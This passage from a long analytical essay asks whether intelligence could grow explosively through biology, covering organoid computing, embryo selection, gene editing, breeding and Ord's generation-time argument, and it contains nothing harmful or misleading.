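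*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a December 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites earlier work by other researchers showing that even an inanimate hydrogel can improve at Pong when connected to electrodes. Improvement at the game is therefore weak evidence that a system learns as a brain does.

Robbins and his colleagues used a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart in a simulation. Their controllers were organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells. Signals to two neurons conveyed the angle of the pole, and the activity of two others pushed the cart. When an organoid's recent performance fell below its longer-term average, a computer stimulated other neurons in the tissue. In one condition it chose them at random, and in another a learning algorithm chose neurons that had helped when stimulated before.

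UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports that, in the published version of the study, organoids reached the standard for success in 46% of training cycles with the algorithm's coaching, against 4.5% with random stimulation. The preprint gave 22.8% and 4.4%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its starting level. The coach was a computer program, which people in this scenario could still use because they have computers and lack only programs that can think.

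Neurons do seem to learn from little experience. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared DishBrain cultures with three standard learning algorithms at Pong. The cultures did better than the algorithms over about 70 rallies, the number a culture plays in a twenty-minute session. After tens of thousands of rallies, all three algorithms had surpassed the level that the cultures had reached. The comparison comes from researchers at Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain. Sample efficiency may not be much of an advantage over software, since a program can play tens of thousands of simulated rallies as fast as its hardware allows.

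Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a computer with living human neurons on a chip. The company advertises that its neural systems need minimal energy and training data "to master complex tasks", but measured results are more modest. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) trained a CL1 culture of about 800,000 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images shrunk to sixteen pixels. The best session reached 95.6% accuracy. With four symbols, accuracy fell to 50.6%, where guessing would give 25%. A session of a thousand images took about three hours, or eleven seconds an image, and the culture then rested for another three hours.

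Even the 95.6% overstates what the neurons learned. Before giving any feedback, the researchers trained a conventional program to translate the culture's responses into digits, and its best accuracy was already 91.9%. With most other ways of encoding the images, accuracy fell once feedback began. All the results come from a single culture, so nobody knows how well they would carry over to another.

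Other demonstrations in 2026 were at a similar level. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported that a culture of 200,000 neurons played the shooting game clumsily, and its character died often. In October, *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) described organoids that processed touch signals from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy. Three organoids together did significantly better than one, and the scientists aren't sure why (*Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing*, 2026).

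In their 2022 paper, Kagan and colleagues suggested that general intelligence in living neurons might in theory arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are inherently efficient. By 2026, software was helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while neurons on chips were still learning to tell a zero from a one. Size accounts for some of the gap. At 800,000 neurons a unit, it would take about 107,500 CL1s to match the 86 billion neurons of one human brain. They would cost about $3.8 billion at the unit price given in TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). They would draw 2.7 megawatts at the 25 watts a unit that Stan (2026) reports in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating in Singapore*, while a brain needs about 20 watts. The cultures would also be separate from one another, without the connections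 that make a brain useful.

Living neurons also show how much a non-digital mind could lose. Nobody can read out what a culture has learned and write it into another, so each one has to learn from scratch. Growing a culture takes weeks or months. In the DishBrain study, regular bursts of synchronized activity appeared after 14 days in mouse cultures, but not until day 73 in human cultures grown by one of the methods. Cultures also die. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) puts the life of the neurons in a CL1 at about six months, although Tangermann's *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (2026) describes organoids that scientists kept growing for five years.

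These may be problems of an early technology. David Haussler, who helped lead the pole-balancing study, thinks lasting improvement will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn. But he says his group does not want to replace computers with brain tissue, and that doing so would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human organoids. Those issues would become more serious as the tissue came to resemble a working brain.

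## Raising human intelligence by biological means

Improving the eight billion human brains that already exist is a more direct use of biology than growing minds from loose neurons. It is the main candidate for a singularity without thinking machines, and the last of the four means on Vinge's 1993 list. In a later comment on his essay, Vinge wrote that even this one depends on better computer hardware, "although in an indirect way". How much it depends on computers varies with the method.

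### Pearce's and Miller's arguments

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) distinguishes between parents changing the genes they pass on and adults editing their own. Gains from the first process build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which Pearce considers a momentous change but "not a BioSingularity". The second process is explosive, with no need to wait for a child to grow up between rounds of editing. These adult "biohackers" would start with single genes, move on to hundreds, and use their improved minds to plan the next round. They might also grow new neurons from stem cells and enlarge their skulls, which no longer have to fit through a birth canal.

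Pearce cites mice that carry extra copies of a gene called NR2B as an example of the difficulty. These mice learn better than others but seem to be more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might also add a pain-dulling variant of another gene, which could have effects of its own. As the combinations multiply, Pearce expects people to rely on "heavy-duty computer software", simulations and narrow AI, so the intelligence explosion he describes would need computers, though not a machine that thinks.

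In *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, the economist James D. Miller argues that parents who could replace an embryo's harmful mutations would have children more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He reasons that everyone carries many rare gene variants, which are more likely to be harmful than helpful because evolution works against the spread of harmful ones. With drugs, brain training and implants as well, he expects people as far above Einstein in mathematical ability as Einstein was above Miller himself. In his review of the book, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Hanson complains that Miller never says which path to superintelligence is likely or when it might succeed.

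Both versions rely on three premises:

1. Intelligence is partly heritable, and biological methods can raise it well beyond the present human range.
2. People would use these methods.
3. The people who became more intelligent would find better methods, and the improvement would be large enough to keep the process going.

The first half of premise 1 has good support. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern summarizes family, twin and genomic studies as showing that genes cause about half of the differences in intelligence between people in the same environment. But heritability describes differences among people who already exist, so it cannot be used to predict how much more intelligent a new person could be.

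Surveys offer some support for premise 2. Dolan (2026) reports in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* that 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But answering a survey is much easier than going through fertility treatment, and Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever go through it.

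Premise 3 is the hardest to test. Leah Libresco, who published Miller's essay on her blog, replied that brilliant children might prefer banking or pure mathematics to anything more disruptive. Pearce would answer that only a small fraction of people need to master the technique. A small rise in average intelligence can also produce many more exceptional people. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points. If the average rose by 7.5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise more than fourfold. More researchers as capable as today's best would speed up research, but their intelligence would still be within the human range.

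### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy embryo selection. Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how much each common variant raises or lowers the average result. A polygenic score is the sum of a person's variants, weighted by these estimates. A clinic collects eggs, fertilizes them in the laboratory, and reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. The parents can choose to transfer the embryo with the highest score first.

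The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

G = iₙ × σ × √(R²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of IQ, 15 points. R² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score explains through people's own genes. The formula halves R² because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. iₙ is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula follows from a standard model of inheritance, which *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) applies to disease risk.

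These are the gains in IQ points for scores of three different strengths:

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 19% | R² = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

The last column matches the estimates that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published in 2014. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Scores explained far less than that at the time, and they still do. Gwern estimated that using the best score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points, or between 0.4 and 0.7 points after allowing for embryos that fail to survive freezing, implant or reach birth.

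By 2026 the scores had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the American company Nucleus says its model explains about 19% of cognitive variation, based on tests with some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Nucleus projects a gap of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Choosing the highest instead of an average one would gain half of that, about 7.2 points, which is close to what the formula gives. This gain comes from a model. Nobody has measured it in children, and the first baby from such multi-trait screening was born only in 2020.

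*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more pessimistic. It estimates that any score of this kind could explain at most 14%, which gives a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. For comparison, one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. The estimate may be lower than Nucleus's partly because short tests measure intelligence poorly, which hides some of the genetic effect. But assuming ten healthy embryos is optimistic, since Gwern puts the median at about five.

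Genetic scores also predict less well within families and for people unlike those geneticists studied to develop them. In a UC Davis magazine article, Emily Merchant says that a recent score for educational attainment explained about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Choosing an embryo for intelligence may also mean passing over the one most likely to survive.

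Regulators and professional bodies are another obstacle. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. In September 2026 an American advertising body recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, because its evidence did not show that it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Live Science (2026) reports that the United Kingdom, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, though loopholes remain.

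Embryo selection depends on computers mostly for reading DNA. The statistics are less of a problem. A study of 400,000 people and a million variants might need one multiplication and one addition for each variant in each person. Ten thousand clerks, each doing one operation a second, could finish in about eleven years of ordinary working hours, although allowing for correlations between neighbouring variants would add a great deal. But they would first need 400 billion readings of DNA. In the late 1970s, chemists read DNA by eye from photographic films, a few hundred letters at a time. Today's machines photograph millions of fragments at once, and programs turn the images into letters. People would probably have to stop selecting embryos if they lost every computer, but they could continue exactly as they do now if they lost only the ability to build thinking machines.

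### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Choosing the best of a thousand embryos gives only about twice the gain of choosing the best of ten, because each further gain requires many more embryos. A better approach is *iterated embryo selection*, which repeats sequencing and selection over several cycles in the laboratory. Scientists would turn cells from many donors into stem cells, grow eggs and sperm from them, and fertilize the eggs. They would then choose the best embryos, take new stem cells from those, and start again. Only embryos from the last cycle would become children.

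Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130. At the accuracy that Nucleus reports, those limits would be about 36 and 72. Real gains would be smaller because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on. The scores would also become less accurate. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with others that do, and each round of reproduction breaks some of these links. To check whether a score still worked after several rounds, researchers would have to raise some of the children and test them.

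The method has partly worked in mice. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups. Researchers have not got as far with human cells. In June 2026 the fertility company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and then into miniature ovaries containing early eggs, but it has yet to grow the eggs to maturity. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes human cells that reached an early stage of sperm production after researchers transplanted them into mice, but did not mature. Delange's *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (2026) discusses the remaining scientific and safety problems with laboratory-grown sperm.

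Another way to make an egg from a skin cell is to put the skin cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) describes preliminary work in which scientists made fertilizable human eggs this way. This could help women without working eggs, but it does not solve the shortage of eggs, because every attempt uses up a donated one.

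Repeated selection needs computers in every cycle, for the same reasons that a single round does. People can culture cells by hand, but without sequencing they would not know which embryos to keep.

### Editing and copying genomes

Genome editing, unlike selection, can introduce variants that neither parent has. In the most common method, CRISPR, a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell repairs the cut, and scientists can use the repair to disable a gene or insert a different sequence. They use computers to design the guide, to search three billion letters of DNA for similar sites that the enzyme might cut by mistake, and to check the result.

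Each genetic edit would probably raise IQ very little. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, that each exists in two equally common versions, and that together they account for half of the variation in IQ. Replacing one unfavourable copy would then add about 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would take about a hundred successful edits. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Scientists also need to know which variants cause differences in IQ, because a polygenic score can include variants that are only inherited along with the real causes, and editing those would not raise IQ.

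On the same assumptions, replacing every unfavourable copy in an average person would add 1,500 IQ points. This absurd result shows that the effects cannot keep adding up far outside the range of people geneticists have studied. IQ scores also have little meaning there, because they rank people against one another. Some increase beyond the human range is plausible, but nobody knows how large it could be.

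Miller's proposal avoids part of this difficulty. An editor who replaces rare variants with common ones doesn't need to know what each one does, only that rare variants tend to be harmful. But finding out which variants are rare requires sequencing thousands of genomes, and that requires computers. Pearce's version faces a further problem. Many of the genes that affect intelligence may act while the brain is developing, so editing them in an adult could have little effect. He also admits that randomized trials of genetic enhancement would take decades because humans live so long.

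Cloning needs much less knowledge, because nobody has to know which genes matter. A technician removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with one from the donor's body, and transfers the resulting embryo to a womb. Embryologists cloned frogs in the 1950s with microscopes and fine glass instruments, so the essential steps do not need a computer. Gwern estimates that clones of the best available donors would be 45 to 60 IQ points above average, but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

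Cloning can make outstanding people more common, but it does not lead to runaway growth in intelligence. Suppose a donor's IQ is 60 points above average and genes account for 70% of the variation in IQ. The donor was probably lucky as well as genetically gifted, so the clones would average 42 points above the mean. About one in seventy would surpass the donor because they had better luck. Cloning one of them would not raise the average of the next clones, because the genes would be the same.

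### Drugs

Drugs act on brains that already exist, so nobody has to wait for a new generation. Chemists find or make a compound, test it on animals and then on volunteers, and compare the results with those of a placebo. Computers speed up the search and the analysis, but people used caffeine and amphetamine before computers existed, and a clerk can calculate the statistics of a small trial by hand.

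Even a weak drug could be valuable if enough researchers took it. Bostrom has pointed out that a drug that improved the work of ten million scientists by 1% would be worth about as much as 100,000 extra scientists. Pearce objects that today's drugs are short-acting and that their benefits, if any, "aren't cumulative", so a second dose does not build on the first. Researchers on a good drug might discover a better one, but this could continue only as long as there were better drugs to find, and a drug can improve an existing brain only so much.

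### Selective breeding

Selective breeding is the one method that certainly needs no computers, since farmers have practised it for thousands of years. Its expected result is given by the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population average, and R is the difference between their children's average and the population average. The heritability h² is the share of variation that comes from genetic effects that add up, which parents reliably pass on. If h² is 0.5 and the parents average 15 points above the population mean, their children will average 7.5 points above it. If h² is one third, the gain would be 5 points.

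If these children have children with one another and nobody selects further, the average stays 7.5 points above today's mean. Another 7.5-point gain requires parents who are 15 points above the new average. If each generation gained 7.5 points, the average would reach the level of the most intelligent person now alive, about 95 points above today's mean, in the thirteenth generation. This assumes that the environment stays the same, that the tests measure what matters, and that heritability does not fall as selection reduces genetic variation.

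Selection can take a population far beyond its original range. In 1896, agronomists in Illinois began selecting maize plants for the oil in their kernels. Over a hundred generations, the oil content rose from about 5% to roughly 20%, and the first half of that work came before digital computers were in common use. However, maize produces a new generation every year, much faster than humans do, and nobody knows whether intelligence would respond to selection as oil content did.

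One round of breeding in this example gains slightly more than Nucleus projects for the best of ten embryos. But for the parents to average 15 points above the mean, only the top 38% of the population could have children. With embryo selection, any couple who can produce several embryos can still have a child of their own.

### Coercion and consent

Governments have tried to control who has children. Francis Galton, who helped found the statistical study of heredity, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. From 1907, American states passed laws under which doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of them poor, disabled or from minorities. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 people under a 1933 law, and later murdered many disabled people. A breeding programme with the figures above would have to restrict far more people than any of these laws did, and continue for centuries.

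Defenders of embryo selection reply that parents now make the choice, not the state. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, still considers it eugenics. Others worry about the combined effect of many free choices. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* reports that critics accused earlier embryo tests of reducing people to their genes, and argued that choosing a child's sex could reinforce discrimination against females. Merchant worries more about how the technology might reshape social institutions than about a genetic divide between those who use it and those who don't. Another objection is the risk to the children, who cannot consent. Pearce answers that ordinary reproduction is an uncontrolled genetic experiment too, though he concedes that this argument "cuts both ways".

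Moral objections and bans are what Chalmers calls defeaters. Miller thinks they would fail, because no world body is strong enough to stop eugenics and no great power would let a rival's children become much more intelligent than its own. Miller may be right about a method that works within a decade or two, but a government is less likely to start a race that it could win only after several generations.

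### Whether reproduction is an extendible method

Chalmers left open whether genetic engineering could turn reproduction into an extendible method. The answer depends on which kind of engineering people use.

Choosing among a couple's embryos can be extended only a little. Better geneticists could make the score more accurate, but only until it captured all the additive genetic variation. If that variation accounts for half of the differences in IQ, the gain from ten embryos is at most 11.5 points, however intelligent the geneticists are. Chalmers describes how a runaway could fade in this way, with a 10% gain in intelligence producing a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Such a series levels off at about 21% above its starting point.

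Repeated selection and breeding can raise intelligence further, because each round starts from the result of the last. They still depend on variants that someone already carries. Editing can also introduce new variants, which makes it the best candidate for an extendible biological method. But once editors had used every helpful variant that exists, they could not use statistics to choose what to try next. They would have to understand how genes direct brain development, or experiment on children and wait for the results. At this stage, more intelligent researchers would have the greatest advantage and the proportionality thesis would matter most.

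A method that is not extendible can still lead to one that is. Chalmers makes this point about brain emulation, which might help people discover better ways of creating intelligence. Breeding, cloning or a good drug could also help, by increasing the number of people able to work out how to edit a brain's genes or build a mind that does not need a brain.

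## How fast intelligence could grow without digital minds

If people could raise their children's intelligence, those children could then look for better methods to use on their own children. This might lead to an intelligence explosion or only to gradual growth, depending on how much intelligence each generation adds and how long a generation takes. The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion is mostly about the size of the gains, but when each step takes a human generation, the time between gains matters at least as much.

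### The amplification argument

Chalmers calls the step from slightly superhuman minds to superintelligence the amplification premise. He supports it with his chain of minds, each of which creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount, δ. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller steps would converge on a limit. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions exclude such steps, since every step must be at least δ. That answers the formal objection, but the argument still depends on the proportionality thesis to guarantee that steps of this size continue.

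If superintelligence means, say, a hundredfold increase in some ability, the gains need to continue for only a limited number of generations. At 10% a generation, it would take 49. The thesis also needs to hold only for some class of minds, which could be people with enhanced brains.

But the argument is weaker for brains than for machines. Chalmers expects superintelligence within decades of the first superhuman minds, based on an added premise that those minds will run on hardware much faster than ours. Enhanced people would still think with neurons. If a generation takes 25 years, 49 generations take 1,225 years.

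The proportionality thesis can also fail outright, because intelligence may have a ceiling or a local peak where improvement gets stuck. Chalmers considers a local peak unlikely, because minds can vary in so many ways and designers can go straight to a promising design without building the intermediate ones. Breeders cannot skip intermediate steps, because people in every generation must be able to survive and have children. People editing genomes might be able to skip them, but only if they understood brains well enough to know which design to aim for.

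Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy discoveries are gone and millions of minds like John von Neumann's accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Each tenfold increase in their number would bring the same small gain, so cloning geniuses would achieve little.

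Chalmers replies that people who were 10% more intelligent would probably make breakthroughs that raised the next generation's intelligence by more than 10%. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed, he adds, but brains cannot be sped up that much.

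### Thorstad's criticism and the replies to it

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this is far too little evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. The example of Turing comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. It also wrongly equates intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems.

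The evidence is weaker still for a biological loop, in which people with enhanced intelligence find better ways of enhancing people. Turing designed a machine, not a way of enhancing people, and nobody has yet completed a step of the biological loop, so its supporters have no favourable observation to extrapolate from.

Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims about growth need extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Supporters of such claims can answer that brains of the same quality did all this research. As Yudkowsky notes, people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers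 in larger or faster brains. Thorstad replies to a similar point about AI that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so better researchers cannot remove it. He is probably right that better researchers would face it too, but they might get much further before it stopped them.

His point about bottlenecks applies especially to people. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. When each generation of people works to make the next more intelligent, childhood is the part that is hard to speed up. Suppose geneticists work for one year of each 25-year generation and spend the other 24 waiting for the children to grow up. Infinitely fast geneticists would then shorten a generation by only 4%.

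Other parts of Thorstad's case don't carry over. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at most linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This argument is about machines, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt it even for them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

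Thorstad also criticizes a model by Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and he supports this with Moore's law. In the working paper that preceded the article, Thorstad (2022) replies that the research effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept the trend going by spending much more. Selection among human genes would probably also get harder, because breeders and embryologists use up the available variation as they go.

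In *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 reply to such criticism, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author separate a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A believer in biological enhancement could also defend a weaker claim, that a few generations of moderate gains might transform science without runaway growth in intelligence.

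They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. Models of this kind often start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord sets out:

rate of progress = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of people, progress is slower than exponential. But if the researchers are programs, making them more efficient lets more of them run on the same chips, so L rises with A. Growth can then explode despite diminishing returns, if λ is greater than β. People can increase L only by having and training children, or by moving workers from other jobs.

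The discussion under the post shows how much this reply depends on copying. A commenter objected that running two identical AI systems is not like hiring two researchers with different ideas and training. The post's author answered that copies of a talented hypothetical researcher, "Ava", could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring different people has to accept less and less talented ones. The commenter replied that a company full of Avas would share all her blind spots. Both assumed that the copies could start work immediately, but a clone of Ava would start as a baby.

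### Why generation time matters

Two loops with the same gain per step can grow at very different speeds. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled after about 1,150 generations. This took two minutes, because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same factor on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only to illustrate the arithmetic, which holds for any loop.

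Many models of an intelligence explosion leave this delay out. They treat capability, A, as growing continuously at a rate kAʳ. If r is greater than 1, the result is singular growth, in which A passes every finite level before some finite date. Ord objects that real loops consist of steps, since a mind has to finish its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of one turn of the loop the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. He proves that growth is singular if and only if

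ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns finish before any given date, and because each gain is finite, so is their total. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling however many turns there are. But if the times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish by a finite date, and A passes every level by then.

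Larger gains cannot make up for turns that shorten too slowly. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so growth is not singular even if every turn multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If the nth turn instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, infinitely many turns fit into about 101 years, and growth is singular even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to A.

A loop with any fixed minimum generation time therefore cannot produce singular growth. If the minimum is 25 years, the loop can turn at most four times in a century. Human population growth is a loop of this kind. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 in which continued hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026. That could never have happened, however large families became, because children need years to grow up before they can have children.

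An intelligence explosion requires ever shorter waits between ideas, even if the ideas arrive at random. In the model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), ideas arrive unpredictably, and an explosion is almost certain if a parameter for the returns to research is above 1 and impossible otherwise. An explosion is possible above 1 because each idea speeds up the arrival of the next and the model sets no minimum wait.

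Intelligence can still grow quickly in a loop with a minimum generation time. If each turn adds A² to A, growth is doubly exponential even when every turn takes equally long. The theorem rules out infinite intelligence in finite time, but superintelligence is a finite level, and a human loop could in principle reach it in a few generations if each gain were enormous. An argument that growth would be slow therefore has to rest on the size of the gains.

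### Four years or many centuries

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known model of shrinking generation times in 1985. As Ord describes it, AIs take over the research that doubles computing speed. Each doubling also doubles the AIs' own speed, so the time to the next doubling halves, as in Chalmers's example, and the whole series finishes within four years.

Each cycle of a human loop might take 25 years and add 7.5 IQ points, the gain from the selective breeding example. The table compares the two.

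| Turns completed | Solomonoff: years elapsed | Solomonoff: computing speed | Human loop: years elapsed | Human loop: rise in average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2× | 25 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4× | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8× | 75 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 16× | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024× | 250 | 75 |

Solomonoff's series cannot describe real machines for long. By the thirty-first doubling, the researchers would have about 0.06 seconds to design, manufacture and install a new kind of chip. Sustaining Moore's law has also taken growing amounts of labour and capital. But the first few doublings break no obvious law of nature, and they would take the process far beyond its starting point.

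The human loop gains 30 IQ points in a century, or three a decade. That is also the usual figure for the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores that many countries recorded in the twentieth century without genetic selection. Hanson argued that Chalmers's conclusion was hardly significant, because the Flynn effect and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that this ignores how long it would take. At three points a decade, people might gain 90 points in 300 years, which he thought could reach AI+ but not AI++.

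His verdict also applies to the loop in the table. Minds above the present human maximum could appear quite early. If IQ followed a bell curve even at the extremes, and the whole world took part, raising the average by 7.5 points would produce about twenty people more intelligent than anyone alive today. But IQ points are no guide to how long it would take to reach minds as far beyond these people as they are beyond mice.

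Strictly speaking, a steady gain of 7.5 points per generation isn't self-improvement, because the method doesn't improve with the people who use it. Breeders with an average IQ of 130 get the same result as breeders with an average of 100. Suppose instead that each generation found ways to make the next gain 10% larger. The total gain would be about 35 points instead of 30 after a century, and about 160 instead of 90 after 300 years. The gains compound slowly because a century has only four generations.

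Measuring the climb in IQ points may understate it. If every 7.5 points doubled a researcher's output, a steady climb in IQ would mean exponential growth in output. But Ord's result shows that changing from a measure to its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity, though it can turn exponential growth into linear growth. On either scale, the human loop completes only four cycles in a century.

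### Short generations in the laboratory

Iterated embryo selection seems to avoid the delay of waiting for each generation to grow up, since it uses cells in a dish. If one round takes six months, geneticists could complete fifty rounds in the time it takes to raise one child.

But the same geneticists choose the embryos in all fifty rounds, with the same brains and much the same knowledge, so the rounds are not fifty cycles of self-improvement. The resulting children can contribute only after they grow up and learn the field. If five rounds take two and a half years and the children need 25 more, the generation time is 27.5 years, slightly longer than with ordinary breeding.

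The laboratory can change the size of each step. On the figures in the previous section, five rounds at the accuracy Nucleus reports could add up to 36 points, which would take more than a century of breeding at 7.5 points a generation. Real gains would be smaller, and the need to test the scores on children would limit the number of rounds.

Starting a new group of children every year would not help much either. After the first 25 years, a new group of adults would arrive each year, but each group would reflect what geneticists knew a generation earlier. Research would get a steady supply of talented people, but each round of genetic improvement would still take about 25 years.

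More intelligent children might learn faster and start research younger. If each generation took 10% less time than the last, beginning at 25 years, infinitely many generations would fit into 250 years. This would meet Ord's condition on time in theory. But the generation time would stop shrinking long before the thirty-fifth generation, which would have less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Even the twentieth would have less than three and a half years to grow up.

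Pearce's plan for adults to edit their own genes is a more promising way to shorten each turn. A turn would still need time for the edit, for its effects on the brain to appear, and for enough research to plan the next edit. If that took five years, twenty turns would fit into a century, and 49 turns would take 245 years. This is much faster than breeding, but it assumes that editing an adult brain can keep producing large gains, which nobody has shown.

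### Limits on brains and on machines

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, writes that physical and biological limits "likely do not allow" a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. He does not argue for this at length, but he later explains why connecting brains to computers would not free the biological brain from its limits. A brain's cognitive capacity is bounded, so any intelligence explosion in an augmented brain would happen in its artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous.

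Hutter uses "singularity" for an infinite change in finite time, and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. He thinks physics will probably prevent a strict singularity even in computers, though they might come close enough to deserve the name. His remark about biology therefore probably means that brains could not come anywhere near one. It doesn't rule out a large but limited rise in human intelligence.

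Chalmers suspects that enhancement with a biological core could only be a first stage. He expects people to replace that core later or design wholly new systems, which assumes that something better than neurons is available. If digital minds were impossible, the second stage would need some other kind of device, and without one, enhancement would stop at the first stage.

Digital loops would also meet limits. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes it good at research. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that growth in an AI explosion would accelerate as machines replaced people and generation times fell, continue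 at a fast but steady exponential rate once those times stopped falling, and finally level off.

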